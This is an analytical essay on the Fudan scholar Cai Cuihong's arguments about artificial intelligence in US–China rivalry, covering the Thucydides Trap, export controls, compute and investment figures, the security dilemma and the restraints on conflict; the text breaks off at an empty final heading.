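# Cai Cuihong on artificial intelligence as a question of great-power competition

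## Who Cai Cuihong is and the theories she draws on

Cai Cuihong (蔡翠红) is a professor of international relations at Fudan University in Shanghai. She studies how technology affects relations between China and the United States, and since 2024 much of her writing has been about artificial intelligence. She argues that AI gives states new ways to pursue a long-standing contest for power, but also ties the two leading AI powers together so closely that the contest need not end in conflict.

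In a 2026 interview with Guancha.cn, *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China*, Cai divides American policy into stages, starting with Donald Trump's first term. The first Trump administration restricted particular Chinese firms, such as the telecommunications company Huawei. The Biden administration restricted the means of making advanced AI. From 2022, its export controls limited the sale to China of advanced chips and the equipment for producing them, and in 2024 it added high-bandwidth memory and more software tools. The second Trump administration also wants other countries to adopt American AI systems and standards. Meanwhile, China has developed its own chips and released strong open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

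### Career and institutions

According to Fudan University's *CAI Cuihong* (2022), Cai took two degrees in biophysics before completing a doctorate in international relations at Fudan in 2002. Her first book, *Internet and International Politics*, came out the next year. Her later books cover American information security strategy (2009), cyber politics in US–China relations (2019, in English 2021) and China's governance of the internet (2025). She has been a visiting scholar at Georgia Tech, Berkeley and, in 2026, Yale.

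Cai turned to AI as the next in a series of technologies. In 2019 she wrote a chapter for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute on AI and strategic stability, roughly the condition in which nuclear powers see no gain in striking first. She had published a paper in 2016 on the phrase "Thucydides Trap" in China–US relations. Her 2025 paper combines the two interests.

Cai is a professor at Fudan University's Center for American Studies and deputy director of the university's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance. She is also listed on the staff of Fudan's Institute of International Studies, which describes itself on its website as a key cooperative research institute of China's foreign ministry for 2025–2027. A state grant from the national social science fund supported her 2025 paper, according to a note on the first page of the Chinese text, *超越“修昔底德陷阱”?*. The grant was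 for a major project on how technological and industrial revolutions affect the world order and how to prepare for the effects.

These ties are relevant because she writes policy advice as well as theory, though they do not make her arguments better or worse. She ends the same paper by recommending that China reduce its dependence on foreign technology, help write global AI standards and become more involved in international research and open-source networks.

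### The texts

Cai sets out her argument in nine texts, which differ a good deal in length and audience.

- May 2024: in *International Competition and Cooperation in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an article for the journal *Contemporary World*, she approaches AI through the power relations between states.
- 2024: in *Escaping the Trap* (2024), Cai and Zhang Luyao warn that the two countries could lock themselves into a new kind of arms race, held in place by five traps that reinforce one another.
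- 3 March 2025: she writes in *People's Daily*, the newspaper of the Chinese Communist Party, on strengthening international governance and cooperation. The article led the theory page, as Fudan University's Chinese profile, *蔡翠红* (2022), records.
- Late 2025: *Beyond the Thucydides Trap* (2025), in *World Politics Studies*, is her main theoretical statement. Here she introduces the "empowerment–disruption effect", by which AI strengthens states and also loosens the system they compete in, and "symbiotic competition", her term for rivalry between states that cannot get free of each other.
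- 2 April 2026: in *Triadic Contest* (2026) she adds the European Union as a third party and proposes a "managed contest", meaning continued rivalry with a minimum of shared rules.
- April 2026: in *AI and New Geopolitics* (2026), an interview with the student journalist Terry Wu for the Asia Experts Forum, she compares AI with nuclear weapons and the internet.
- 14 May 2026: in *Shared safety responsibility* (2026), a column for the state-run English-language newspaper *China Daily*, she proposes guardrails such as incident reporting and crisis communication.
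- August 2026: in the interview with Guancha.cn, a Chinese news site, she discusses American policy, the bottlenecks each country faces and the areas where they might cooperate.
- 17 August 2026: in *Widening scope of digital and AI governance* (2026), another *China Daily* column, she argues that the rivalry has spread from single technologies to whole ecosystems and the rules that govern them.

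The 2025 paper, thirty pages with footnotes, deserves the most weight. The columns are short pieces for general readers, in which she mostly applies ideas she defends elsewhere.

### The Thucydides Trap

In his history of the fifth-century BC war between Athens and Sparta, the Athenian general Thucydides traced the war to the growth of Athens and the fear this caused in Sparta. The American political scientist Graham Allison generalized this into the claim that when a rising power threatens to displace a ruling one, war follows more often than not, even if neither side wanted it. According to Jeremy Cliffe of the *New Statesman*, Allison first made this claim in 2012.

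The Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File* (2015), from Allison's project at Harvard, lists sixteen such rivalries over five hundred years, twelve of which ended in war. The rivalry between Portugal and Spain is one of the four that did not. In the 1490s Columbus's voyages suddenly made Spain a competitor for overseas empire, and rumours spread that the Portuguese king was preparing a fleet to seize the new islands. The pope drew a line dividing new discoveries between the two crowns, Portugal rejected it, and in 1494 they agreed on another line further west. Allison's team explains the peace partly by exhaustion from earlier wars and partly by the threat of excommunication, which neither monarch could risk, whereas no arbiter has comparable power over Washington and Beijing.

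Despite its title, Allison's 2017 book *Destined for War* does not argue that war is inevitable, a word that comes from the usual English translation of Thucydides. The Belfer Center's summary, also titled *Destined for War*, calls war "the most likely outcome" and describes the book's purpose as preventing it.

Cai argues against the stronger version. In the 2025 paper she describes the Trap as the claim that a transfer of power necessarily brings conflict, and she argues that AI weakens its "determinism". If she shows that war between China and the United States is avoidable, she has refuted Thucydides's sentence taken literally, but Allison already agrees that it is avoidable. To answer him, she would have to show the harder claim that AI makes war less likely than his historical record suggests.

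That record is itself weak evidence. Twelve of the sixteen cases, or 75 percent, ended in war, but Hanania, in *The "Thucydides Trap" Does Not Explain Geopolitics*, objects that Allison defines his terms loosely, leaves out other causes of war and selects his cases in a way that biases the result. A search through history for great rivalries tends to find those that became famous because they ended in war. The sample is also so small that reclassifying two of the wars would lower the share to 62.5 percent. The sixteen cases are a reasonable warning, but they are not enough to estimate the probability of war in the present case.

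Gao Zhikai, a professor at Soochow University, objects for a different reason. In *高志凯：满足这两个前提，中美终将迎来“不可避免的和平”* (2026), an interview on Phoenix Television's news site, 凤凰网, he points out that every war in Allison's book was conventional and concludes that the theory cannot apply to two nuclear powers. He is right about the wars, but Allison does not ignore nuclear rivalry, since the Belfer Center presents American strategy in the Cold War as a model for avoiding war. That example arguably helps Gao's case because the nuclear rivalry never became a direct war, though a single example cannot show that nuclear weapons were the reason.

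The phrase has also become part of diplomacy. De Guzman (2026), in *Xi Warns Trump of ‘Thucydides’ Trap’* for *Time*, reported that Xi Jinping raised it with Trump in May 2026 and wondered whether the two countries could overcome the Trap. On 19 November, at a meeting with the American and Russian presidents in Shenzhen, Xi said that the Trap was by no means fate and that the outcome depended on what the major powers chose. Cai's conclusion agrees with this official position, but Xi appealed to political choice, while she looks for restraints in the structure of the relationship. She finds them in supply chains, common dangers and networks of researchers, which would constrain leaders whatever they preferred.

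### From fear to coercion

Allison's pattern does not explain how fear leads to fighting. One mechanism is the security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe, so both end up arming. This can happen even when neither state has bad intentions, because neither can be sure what the other intends.

One of Allison's own cases is a good example. In the 1620s Albrecht von Wallenstein, the general of the Hapsburg emperor, planned a fleet in the Baltic. He regarded it as purely defensive because he feared that Sweden would intervene in Germany. The Swedish king, Gustavus Adolphus, took the fleet as proof that the Hapsburgs meant to contain his country, and argued for attacking before they could reach Sweden. He invaded Germany in 1630. Wallenstein's precaution helped bring about the intervention it was meant to prevent, although the Belfer Center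 notes that Gustavus also had ambitions of his own, which grew with his victories.

Cai applies this reasoning to technology. In her May 2026 column, she warns that the harder each country tries to secure itself through a technological lead, the less secure both may become if they share no guardrails. Her usual example is export controls and China's drive for self-sufficiency.

Controls of that kind work only because the two economies are connected. On this point Cai draws on Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, political scientists at American universities, who coined the term "weaponized interdependence" in 2019 for the use of key points in global networks to coerce others. They argued that in many networks most of the traffic runs through a few hubs, and that a government with legal power over a hub can watch what passes through it or cut an opponent off. They were responding to older liberal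 theories, which held that trade makes states depend on one another and so gives each a reason to keep the peace.

Chip production has such a hub in the Netherlands, where the company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. In her interview with Wu, Cai explains the theory as an account of how a state can turn control over supply-chain chokepoints into political leverage. She puts less emphasis on surveillance, the other half of the theory.

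Weaponized interdependence is a useful concept for Cai, but it also complicates her argument. Her case for restraint depends on economic ties that make conflict more damaging, and Farrell and Newman show that the same ties can be used as weapons. Whether the ties restrain the rivals or provoke them depends on which rival could do without the other sooner, and that changes as China builds substitutes.

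The last idea is structural power, which the British scholar Susan Strange set out in *States and Markets* (1988). It is the ability to shape the arrangements within which everyone else has to act. Strange distinguished it from relational power, the ability to make someone do what they would not otherwise do, and located it in four areas: security, production, finance and knowledge. For example, a bank in Jakarta that settles its trades in dollars has to take account of American rules even if no American official has ever contacted it.

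Cai writes of "structural power competition" throughout the 2025 paper without citing Strange, and she divides structural power differently, into technological resources, institutions and rules, and the shaping of what people believe. Her ideas are still clearly similar to Strange's, particularly her view that whoever writes the technical standards for AI gains an advantage over those who must follow them. Unlike Strange, she does not treat finance as a structure in its own right. It appears in her paper mainly as investment in AI companies, where the United States led China by almost twelve to one in 2024.

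Most of these theories come from Western scholarship, largely from the United States. Allison, Farrell and Newman all work there, and so did John Herz and Robert Jervis, who developed the security dilemma. Much of Cai's evidence is American too. She takes her figures on computing power from a Federal Reserve note and her comparison of AI models from Stanford University, and she quotes the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence to show that Washington itself saw drawbacks in a complete break with China. Her use of American data makes her argument against American fatalism harder for American readers to dismiss. The idea of symbiosis, however, has Chinese roots. She cites Su Changhe and Jin Yingzhong, who had written about international society as a form of coexistence a decade earlier.

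Cai criticizes existing research for mostly treating AI as a tactical tool for doing particular jobs better and neglecting its effect on the international order as a whole. She finds no single precedent in earlier technologies. Nuclear weapons, in her account, gave the great powers a reason to avoid direct war because each could destroy the other, while information technology brought cyberattacks and new forms of conflict. AI might speed up a rising state's growth and so deepen the ruling state's fears, or shared risks and common rules might restrain both. The 2025 paper examines whether AI strengthens or restrains the conflict between a ruling and a rising power.

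## How AI redistributes power, and whether one state can dominate it

Cai starts from the empowerment–disruption effect, meaning that AI helps states compete better in the ways they already do and also changes who competes and what they compete over.

### Empowerment and disruption

AI increases military, economic and administrative power. In war, it shortens the time between finding a target and acting on it. Cai's example in the 2025 paper is Project Maven, a Pentagon programme begun in 2017 that applies machine learning to satellite images. She writes that it raised the number of targets identified per hour from about 30 to 80. Swarms of cheap autonomous drones can also wear down expensive equipment such as carrier groups and air defences. Drones make using force politically easier because they put fewer soldiers at risk. As a result, Cai expects that some middle-sized powers will be able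 to challenge larger ones.

In the economy, computing power, data and algorithms become the scarce inputs that land and labour used to be, and Cai compares computing power with oil and steel. Governments already subsidize computing power. The United States pays companies to build chip factories, and several Chinese cities help small firms pay for computing time.

AI helps a government administer by expanding what it can know. Officials who once relied on surveys and statistics can follow economic cycles, public opinion, epidemics and early signs of social conflict almost as they happen. Cai treats this as a gain in stability and says little about the harm to the people being observed.

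AI blurs the line between war and peace. Deepfakes and automated propaganda can divide a society or sway an election without a declaration of war, so states have to defend against them constantly. Companies also gain standing, because they own the computing power, data and cloud services that governments need. Cai cites the software company Palantir, which signed an agreement worth up to $10 billion with the US Army in 2025, and the satellite and cloud companies involved in the war in Ukraine. A company that can cut off a service has a kind of power that once belonged to states. In the abstract of *Theoretical Responses to Algorithmic Power's Intervention in Global Governance* (2026), she calls this "algorithmic power" and lists data dominance, delegated decisions and standard-setting as the ways it works. Finally, states compete less over territory and weapons and more over technical standards,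 which can keep competitors out of the most profitable markets.

The two halves of Cai's scheme overlap. She treats the Palantir agreement as a sign that companies are gaining on states, but the Army signed it to gain a capability, so it is an equally good example of empowerment. She also offers no way to tell which effect is larger in a given case. The scheme is useful as a list of things to look for, but it doesn't let us predict whether a particular advance in AI will help the stronger state or reduce its power.

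### Three structures of power

Cai argues that AI changes states' relative positions because it strengthens them unequally. She also argues that they compete for position in her three structures of power: technical resources, institutions and cognition.

Technical resources are chips, computing power, research, talent and military applications. According to Cai, the United States and its allies supply more than 90 percent of advanced chip-making equipment. China holds about 60 percent of the world's AI patents, though American patents are cited far more on average.

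Institutions are the standards and laws that AI developers have to follow. American influence over them is mostly informal. The US standards agency NIST published a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, and companies around the world use it as a reference. The European Union passes laws and relies on the size of its market to make foreign companies comply. China issued binding rules for generative AI in 2023 and promotes its approach through digital projects abroad.

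Cognition covers state propaganda, the values that developers build into algorithms, and the power to define words such as "safety" and "risk". For example, if foreign regulators adopt one country's definition of a safe model, that country's companies already meet it, while their rivals have to adapt.

She concludes that only a state ahead in all three structures can be truly dominant. That is a demanding test, and she supplies figures only for technical resources (chips, money and models).

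### What the figures measure

Cai takes the shares of computing power from the Federal Reserve note *The State of AI Competition in Advanced Economies* (Haag, 2025) and the investment and model figures from Stanford's annual AI Index. She cites the 2024 values in the 2025 paper and the 2025 values in the Guancha.cn interview and her May 2026 column.

| Measure | United States | China | Ratio | Origin |
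|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-end AI compute | about 74% | about 14% | 5 to 1 | Haag |
| Private AI investment, 2024 | $109.1 billion | $9.3 billion | 12 to 1 | AI Index 2025 |
| Private AI investment, 2025 | – | – | 23 to 1 | AI Index 2026 |
| Notable AI models, 2024 | 40 | 15 | 2.7 to 1 | AI Index 2025 |
| Notable AI models, 2025 | 59 | 35 | 1.7 to 1 | AI Index 2026 |

The compute shares need the most care because they rest on AI supercomputers that researchers could identify, only an estimated 10 to 20 percent of the world total, according to a caption in Haag's note that the blog Awesome Capital (2025) reproduced. If Chinese operators disclose less than American ones, the real gap is smaller. Aberdeen Investments' *Who's winning the AI race* gives a similar estimate, with about 70 percent for American firms and 10 percent for Chinese firms. The American lead is much narrower in servers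 of all kinds. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026) gives 33.4 million for the United States and 21.2 million for China. The large American advantage is thus in specialized AI hardware, which the export controls cover.

White House economic advisers used the same 2024 investment figures to argue that the United States is clearly ahead, according to Nextgov's *Trump policies are helping ensure the US leads in global AI revolution* (2026). Cai is more careful with the newer figure, which shows a 23-fold gap. She warns against reading it as the gap in total spending, because it covers only private money and leaves out China's government funds and public infrastructure.

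Counts of "notable" models depend on the criteria used. MUFG, using data from the research group Epoch AI, counts 104 American and 62 Chinese language models for 2025, far more than the AI Index does. But the ratio of American to Chinese models is nearly the same in both sources, at about 1.7 to 1, which makes it more trustworthy than either total.

Between 2024 and 2025, the American lead in private investment almost doubled while its lead in models shrank. Chinese laboratories may be spending more efficiently, public money may be filling the gap, or each extra dollar may yield fewer models than the last. The figures are consistent with all three explanations, but they show that a country's share of private investment is a poor predictor of its share of models.

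### American policy and the word "hegemony"

The aim of American restrictions has changed with each of Cai's three stages. The first Trump administration tried to keep American technology from organizations it didn't trust, through tools such as the Entity List, a register of organizations that need a licence to receive American goods. The Biden administration focused on what limits how capable a country's AI can become, and controlled points along the whole chain from chip design to model training. Officials called this a "small yard" with a "high fence", meaning strict protection for a few technologies. Cai objects that the range of protected technologies kept growing.

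In its AI Action Plan of 2025, the second Trump administration promises allies a full American "stack" of hardware, models, software, applications and standards. Cai finds this administration more willing to make deals than its predecessor, and its treatment of Nvidia's H20 chip fits her description. Nvidia had designed the chip for the Chinese market to comply with earlier rules. Washington banned its export in April 2025, as the Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* recounts, but relented that summer.

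Cai often describes American policy as hegemony (*baquan* in Chinese), a usually accusatory word that she uses in two senses. In the abstract of *Technological Hegemony and the Paradox of "Superpower"* (2019), technological hegemony is a strategy that a government pursues through trade barriers, sanctions, technology blockades and pressure on other countries. She argued that this strategy was failing. Elsewhere she uses hegemony to mean a position that a state holds. Cai and Wang (2025), in *Leading the tech revolution*, write of the "relative decline" of American hegemony, and in the 2025 paper Cai argues that AI makes hegemony hard for any single actor to attain.

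The two senses are compatible, because a government can pursue dominance without achieving it. Cai's 2026 article for *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main journal, is harder to reconcile with them. The newsletter Tracking People's Daily translated it in *Cai Cuihong on the Nature & Harms of America's Digital Hegemony*. Cai defines digital hegemony as the use of combined advantages in technology, platforms, data, rules and narratives to dominate the global order. Her main example is the United States, which has advantages along the whole technology chain, from hardware to applications. Amazon, Microsoft and Google alone received 63 percent of the world's spending on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2025.

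According to the 2025 paper, by contrast, no country or company can control the whole chain. The two texts differ partly because the *Qiushi* article covers the entire digital economy, including phones and social media, but both mention Nvidia's chips and OpenAI's models. If the United States leads in technology, rules and narratives, as the *Qiushi* article says, it comes close to meeting the test for dominance that Cai set a year earlier.

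The newsletter's author makes a different criticism, that Cai treats the interests of American companies and the American state as the same despite public disputes between them. Her interview with Guancha.cn supports this criticism. In it, she describes Nvidia lobbying to keep selling its less advanced chips to China, Anthropic supporting strict controls, and Meta favouring open models. She also gives the independence of companies as a reason why AI power is dispersed, which is hard to reconcile with her account in another text of the same companies concentrating power in Washington's hands.

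### Can one state dominate?

Cai's argument that no single state can monopolise AI begins with the companies that produce it. The bottom level consists of chip designers, factories and data centres, and its leading companies are Nvidia, Taiwan's TSMC and South Korea's Samsung. Developers such as OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba build models on this hardware, and applications such as TikTok reach the public. Different companies lead at each level, and their governments do not fully control them.

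The supply chain spreads power further. American firms dominate chip design and the software used for it, a Dutch firm makes the most advanced lithography machines, Japan supplies materials and equipment, and Taiwan and South Korea manufacture the best chips. Mainland China is the largest market for chips and does a large share of rare-earth refining and of chip packaging and testing. No country can do all of this alone, so a country that tries to cut off a rival also harms itself, which Cai calls "structural mutual harm".

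This is a good argument against monopoly, but a state can dominate without owning every link. It needs to control a few links that others cannot replace and to have the cooperation of whoever holds the rest. Most of the companies Cai lists at the hardware level are in the United States or in places that depend on it for security. Her own figure of 90 percent for chip-making equipment combines the shares of the United States and its allies. One camp may therefore hold most of the leverage even if ownership is spread across many firms.

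That camp is not fully united. According to the Cairo Review essay, Japan and the Netherlands unwillingly joined the controls that Washington announced in October 2022, and were still resisting parts of them in 2025. China also has chokepoints. By May 2025 it had responded to the controls by banning exports of critical minerals and rare earths, and the essay predicted that some electric-car makers would halt production. Each side can hurt the other, which is some evidence for Cai's view that neither can dictate terms.

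Cai's American evidence for this interdependence is more mixed than she suggests. She quotes the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence on the drawbacks of a complete break, but in the same passage the commission recommends targeted decoupling. Its members accepted that the American and Chinese economies were entangled and concluded that Washington should choose carefully which ties to cut.

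The uneven distribution of compute is the most serious difficulty for Cai's argument, but the American lead of roughly five to one in observed AI computing power has not produced an equal lead in models. According to White House advisers quoted by Nextgov, in 2024 the United States had 154 of the 331 AI models trained with more than 10^23 operations, which is less than half. GPT-3, a model from 2020, took about that much computation to train, so passing the threshold does not place a developer at the frontier. The count does show that developers outside the United States can also train large models.

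However, a model also needs chips after training, every time someone uses it. A country with five times as many chips can serve more users, run more AI agents and try more research ideas. Two countries with equally good models could still get very different amounts of work from them. Cai's case for dispersal is therefore stronger for building a model than for running one on a large scale.

She also describes forces that push towards concentration of power. According to the 2025 paper, leading countries can build feedback loops in which computing power, data and better models reinforce one another. In *Triadic Contest* she writes that general-purpose models create "winner-takes-all dynamics", though she also thinks a single hegemonic winner unlikely. A JPMorganChase report says that models such as Anthropic's Mythos, which finds software weaknesses that experts have missed, could widen gaps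 in capability overnight, but that China will develop comparable technology. This evidence makes a temporary lead quite possible, but not a permanent monopoly. It doesn't settle whether a temporary lead could be decisive. Cai's description of the American position in *Triadic Contest* as "commanding, though not irreversible" is more accurate than her claim that no one can hold the whole chain.

### Do export controls backfire?

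Supporters of controls argue that a government can restrict advanced chips because they are physical objects that only a few companies can make, whereas algorithms spread through papers and published models. The Cairo Review essay, which opposes the policy, traces it to researchers who first wanted to prevent the misuse of AI in general. During 2021 and 2022, attention shifted to China. American officials feared that it would use advanced AI for military purposes, or gain a strategic advantage by reaching human-level AI first.

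Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made the most ambitious version of the argument in a 2024 essay. He proposed that a coalition of democracies should secure its supply of chips, delay its adversaries' access to them and use AI to achieve military superiority. It would then offer to share the benefits with countries that supported it. His colleague Jack Clark made a more modest case for the chip controls in May 2025, saying that DeepSeek might come closer to the leading American AI companies if it had unlimited computing power.

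Against this, the Cairo Review essay puts the cost to the chip industry in the hundreds of billions of dollars, spread over American, Dutch and Korean firms. It also argues that China's leading AI developers are civilian companies with few or no military links, and that the policy blocks cooperation on safety. The companies' civilian status is a weak objection, since Cai herself stresses how easily civilian AI can be put to military use. The financial cost is a stronger objection, because lost sales leave chip companies with less to spend on research.

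None of this proves that the controls backfire in the most important sense, by making Chinese AI stronger than it would otherwise be. Huawei has developed its Ascend chips as a substitute for Nvidia's, but they may still be worse than the chips they replace. No one knows how Chinese developers would have done with free access to American chips, so no one can show that the controls have helped them.

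Cai is now more cautious on this point than many critics of the policy. In 2019 she argued that technological hegemony was already weakening the United States by reducing its competitiveness, distorting supply chains and straining alliances. But the US lead in private AI investment has doubled, which is hard to reconcile with a general loss of competitiveness. In August 2026, when Guancha.cn asked whether American pressure might strengthen China's AI industry, she said it could, but not automatically. She expects higher costs at first, then a drive to find substitutes, and perhaps a reshaped technology ecosystem in the long run. If Chinese firms merely duplicate one another's efforts or settle for inferior substitutes, the pressure could make the gap permanent.

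She acknowledges that, besides chip design, China lacks advanced manufacturing, high-bandwidth memory, packaging and the software that developers need to use its chips. Its hospitals, factories and laboratories hold much data, but in incompatible formats. She says the United States has different problems, including slow construction of power plants and grids, dependence on TSMC, uncertain visas for foreign researchers and doubtful returns on its enormous investment. The consultancy BCG Henderson Institute (2026) found that China had continued to narrow the gap in compute while the United States kept its overall lead through talent and capital.

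### How far behind the Chinese models are

AI Index figures in Cai's paper show that Chinese and American models were almost level on important benchmarks by the end of 2024, after a double-digit gap a year earlier. In the summer of 2026, Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, caused alarm in Washington because it was cheap, freely available and good at complex tasks. Cai argues that it shows years of chip controls had failed to keep Chinese models from reaching the frontier. She adds that its developers acknowledge in their technical report that it trails the strongest closed American models overall.

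Kimi K3 is good evidence that the controls did not stop China's progress, but they may still have slowed it, since without them the gap between Chinese and American models might have closed. Aberdeen Investments mentions reports that DeepSeek and other Chinese firms trained models on smuggled chips, so some of the progress may have depended on the restricted hardware. In late 2026 the best Chinese open-weight models are still some months behind the best public American ones. The full gap is probably larger, because the leading American laboratories have stronger systems that they have not released.

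Cai thinks the size of this gap matters less than it did. She describes the competition as moving from "scarcity" to "diffusion". Under scarcity, the winner is whoever has the most capable model and can deny rivals the means to match it. Under diffusion, states and companies also compete over how quickly AI spreads, how widely industry uses it and whose tools foreign developers build on. A model slightly behind the best can win many users if it is free and easy to adapt. She expects American restrictions on Chinese models would speed up this change, because Chinese developers would stop measuring themselves against American closed models and organize around a worldwide open-source community instead.

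Cai herself treats the change as only partial. Asked about the American AI scholar Gary Marcus's argument that the United States cannot win the race and should explore cooperation, she replied that model capabilities spread readily while chips, computing power, data and platforms remain scarce. Anyone can download an open Chinese model, but running it takes some of that scarce hardware, and outside China it often runs on Nvidia chips or in an American company's cloud. Washington is already discussing whether to restrict American firms from hosting Chinese models, and Cai expects that procurement rules, security warnings and legal risk could keep these models out of much of the American market without a formal ban.

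## The security dilemma and the limits on conflict

In *The shaping of strategic stability by artificial intelligence*, her 2019 chapter for the Stockholm institute, Cai wrote that the world was entering "a new cold war, this time driven by AI". In the original Cold War, strategic stability meant that neither side had an incentive to strike first or to build more weapons. Cai argued that this had grown into "complex strategic stability", in which cyberweapons, space systems and AI matter alongside warheads, and more states can upset the balance.

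Cai and Dai Liting developed the idea further in a Chinese-language paper, *The Impact Path of Artificial Intelligence on Shaping the Composite Strategic Stability* (2022), using a model to examine how AI affects this wider balance. By 2026 Cai no longer expected a world divided in two as in the Cold War, because she had come to see restraints in AI as well as dangers.

### Four sources of insecurity

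In the 2025 paper, Cai gives four reasons why AI worsens the security dilemma. One is that power can shift faster. A lead in AI reinforces itself, and each advance spreads into drones, intelligence analysis, drug design and logistics. Cai expects the balance between two states to change within years, whereas earlier shifts took decades. The ruling state then has less time to learn whether the rising one is dangerous, and more reason to act on suspicion.

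Later in the paper, Cai uses the same speed to argue against the Thucydides Trap, which she says assumes a slow, linear transfer of power. But even if the theory fits fast transitions badly, they may be no safer than slow ones.

AI models are also hard to measure. American and Soviet planners could compare numbers of warheads and missiles and their explosive yield, and check the figures with satellites and treaty inspections, but no comparable count exists for a model. Cai borrows three degrees of opacity from the philosopher Vincent Müller: a user may not know what a system is doing, an analyst may be unable to work out why, and some systems may be impossible to analyse even in principle. Each government can therefore easily overestimate or underestimate the other. Cai mentions Chinese worries about hidden American leads in model compression and in data for military use.

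Müller's degrees describe how well anyone, including its makers, understands a model. A rival government usually has the simpler problem of having no access to the model at all. Governments can agree to reduce secrecy, but such an agreement cannot make a neural network easier to understand. Nuclear arsenals were also hard to count until both sides developed ways of doing so. In the late 1950s many American politicians believed in a "missile gap" in Moscow's favour, until satellite photographs disproved it.

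Cai's third reason is that each side fears its position will worsen if it waits. Washington fears that China will soon overtake the United States because of its data, factories and wide use of AI. Beijing fears that export controls and American alliances will keep China in a lower position permanently. Each may therefore take offensive steps in the name of defence. The two forecasts contradict each other, so at least one government is acting on a mistaken forecast.

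Finally, civilian progress looks like military progress. In Cai's account, software that interprets medical scans or organizes deliveries can be used for reconnaissance and targeting with little modification. A state cannot prove that its AI will remain civilian, so better observation would not solve this problem. Cai probably makes the conversion sound too easy. *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications* (Qi, 2026) points to the shortcomings and uncertainties that armies face when they try to get the promised benefits from AI. But a cautious rival may prepare for the conversion whether or not it works.

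### From chip controls to tighter chip controls

Export controls show how these fears reinforce one another, even though both governments can describe every step as defensive. Cai traces the controls to American anxiety about a shrinking lead, which Washington tries to protect by restricting advanced chips. Beijing sees the restrictions as an attempt to hold China down, so it pays for more computing infrastructure and backs domestic substitutes such as Huawei's processors. Each Chinese success then convinces Washington that its lead is shrinking faster, which strengthens the case for tighter controls.

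Events since 2022 partly fit this loop. Washington widened its chip controls in 2024 and was discussing limits on Chinese models by 2026. But Cai does not show that Chinese self-reliance caused the later rules. In *Triadic Contest* she describes some of them as a way to close loopholes, a reason Washington would have had even if Huawei had made no progress. The American reversal over Nvidia's H20 chip in 2025 also shows that a government can loosen its controls while the rivalry continues.

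Qi, who teaches at Peking University, doubts that the term "security dilemma" fully describes the military side of this competition. In the classic dilemma, both states would accept the existing balance if they could trust each other. Qi argues that China and the United States each hope to use AI to change the balance in their own favour. If he is right, better information would remove only part of the conflict, because some of each side's fears about the other are true.

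Cai and Zhang described a military version of the loop in *Escaping the Trap* in 2024. They argued that AI changes the traditional arms race by speeding up the flow of information and altering how states weigh costs against benefits. The abstract does not name the five traps they warn of. It is fairly even-handed about the race. Both countries are speeding up work on intelligent weapons, and China regards the American ones as an attempt to contain it.

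Chinese policy advice can itself add to the arms race. Ding and Jiang (2025), in *美国军备人工智能化对中美战略稳定的冲击*, argue that American military AI makes a pre-emptive nuclear strike more likely and could set off an arms race. They recommend that China greatly improve its own AI-enabled forces while promoting global rules. An American planner could easily take the call for stronger forces as evidence of a Chinese threat.

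### Striking first, and who decides

Cai takes the idea of "AI-enabled first-move instability" from RAND, an American research organization. Cyberattacks, electronic jamming and automated propaganda could damage an opponent's command systems, communications and public support before fighting begins. A state that expects such an attack may lose its ability to respond if it waits. AI therefore makes attacks more effective and restraint riskier. Automated decisions could also escalate a crisis faster than diplomats can calm it.

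Qi applies similar reasoning to nuclear forces. If AI helps the stronger side find the weaker side's nuclear weapons, the stronger side may be tempted to destroy them, and the weaker side may conclude that it has to use them before they are destroyed.

If machines act this fast, it becomes unclear who is responsible for what they do. In her interview with Wu, Cai divides responsibility among three stages:

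- **Design:** people set the system's objectives, training data and rules of engagement.
- **Deployment:** people decide where the system may operate and under what conditions.
- **Operation:** a person may have to approve each action, or may only supervise and be able to override the system. In the fastest cases, such as missile defence or drone swarms, the system may act alone.

She concludes that speed moves human control from the moment of firing back to design and deployment, and does not abolish it.

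This is a reasonable way to assign blame but a less convincing account of control. Cai argues in the 2025 paper that AI models are opaque, and designers cannot fully control in advance what they cannot predict. An officer who approved a system months earlier also cannot judge whether today's radar signal is an attack or a fault. Cai does not accept such a shift for nuclear weapons, and she told Guancha.cn that people must keep control of the decision to use them.

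### What holds the rivals back

Besides economic ties, Cai cites dangers that neither country can handle alone as a limit on conflict. False information, attacks on power grids and the loss of control over advanced AI can spread across borders. In her May 2026 column she adds the threat from small groups, which could use AI agents and hacking tools to do damage that once required a state. She cites the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, in which China and the United States acknowledged the risks of the most advanced AI, as evidence that such dangers produce cooperation. However, the declaration imposed no binding duties, so signing it required little of either country. Qi cautions that recognizing a common risk is not enough to overcome mutual suspicion.

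Cai argues that safety work can reassure a rival, unlike the precautions that drive the security dilemma. If China makes its models more transparent, easier to control and better tested, Washington has less reason to fear an accident and is less likely to misjudge what they can do. She is right about accidents, since each country is safer if the other's systems do not malfunction, but her argument is weaker for deliberate use. A drone that reliably obeys orders is less likely to start a war by mistake, but it is also more useful for fighting one. Testers who search a model for dangerous hacking abilities also learn what an attacker could do with it.

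The third restraint is the community of researchers and programmers who share papers, tests and code across borders, often through websites such as GitHub and Hugging Face. Cai calls these networks shock absorbers. Common tests help each side see what the other's models can do, and engineers can keep talking when officials are not. She admits that national rivalry can divide such communities, and it is already weakening them. In *Triadic Contest*, published a few months later, she reports that Chinese researchers face growing barriers to working with Western institutions.

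Open-weight models may reduce fear between Washington and Beijing while adding to the dangers they share. An American laboratory can download a Chinese model and test it, which makes exaggerated fears harder to sustain, though open releases reveal nothing about the models that either military keeps secret. But Cai warns that armies could quickly turn open models into weapons, and that arms makers around the world can use Meta's released Llama models. A release gives little military advantage to a rival country with a model of similar quality, but far more to a small group that could never have trained one.

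Most of these restraints act slowly. A leader planning a war would have to consider broken supply chains and lost research ties, but those losses would matter much less in a crisis lasting minutes, when each side believed the other had begun to attack. Cai never weighs these restraints against the four sources of insecurity she identifies. She gives good reasons to think conflict is avoidable, which Allison already accepts, but she does not establish that AI makes it less likely.

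### From symbiotic competition to managed contest

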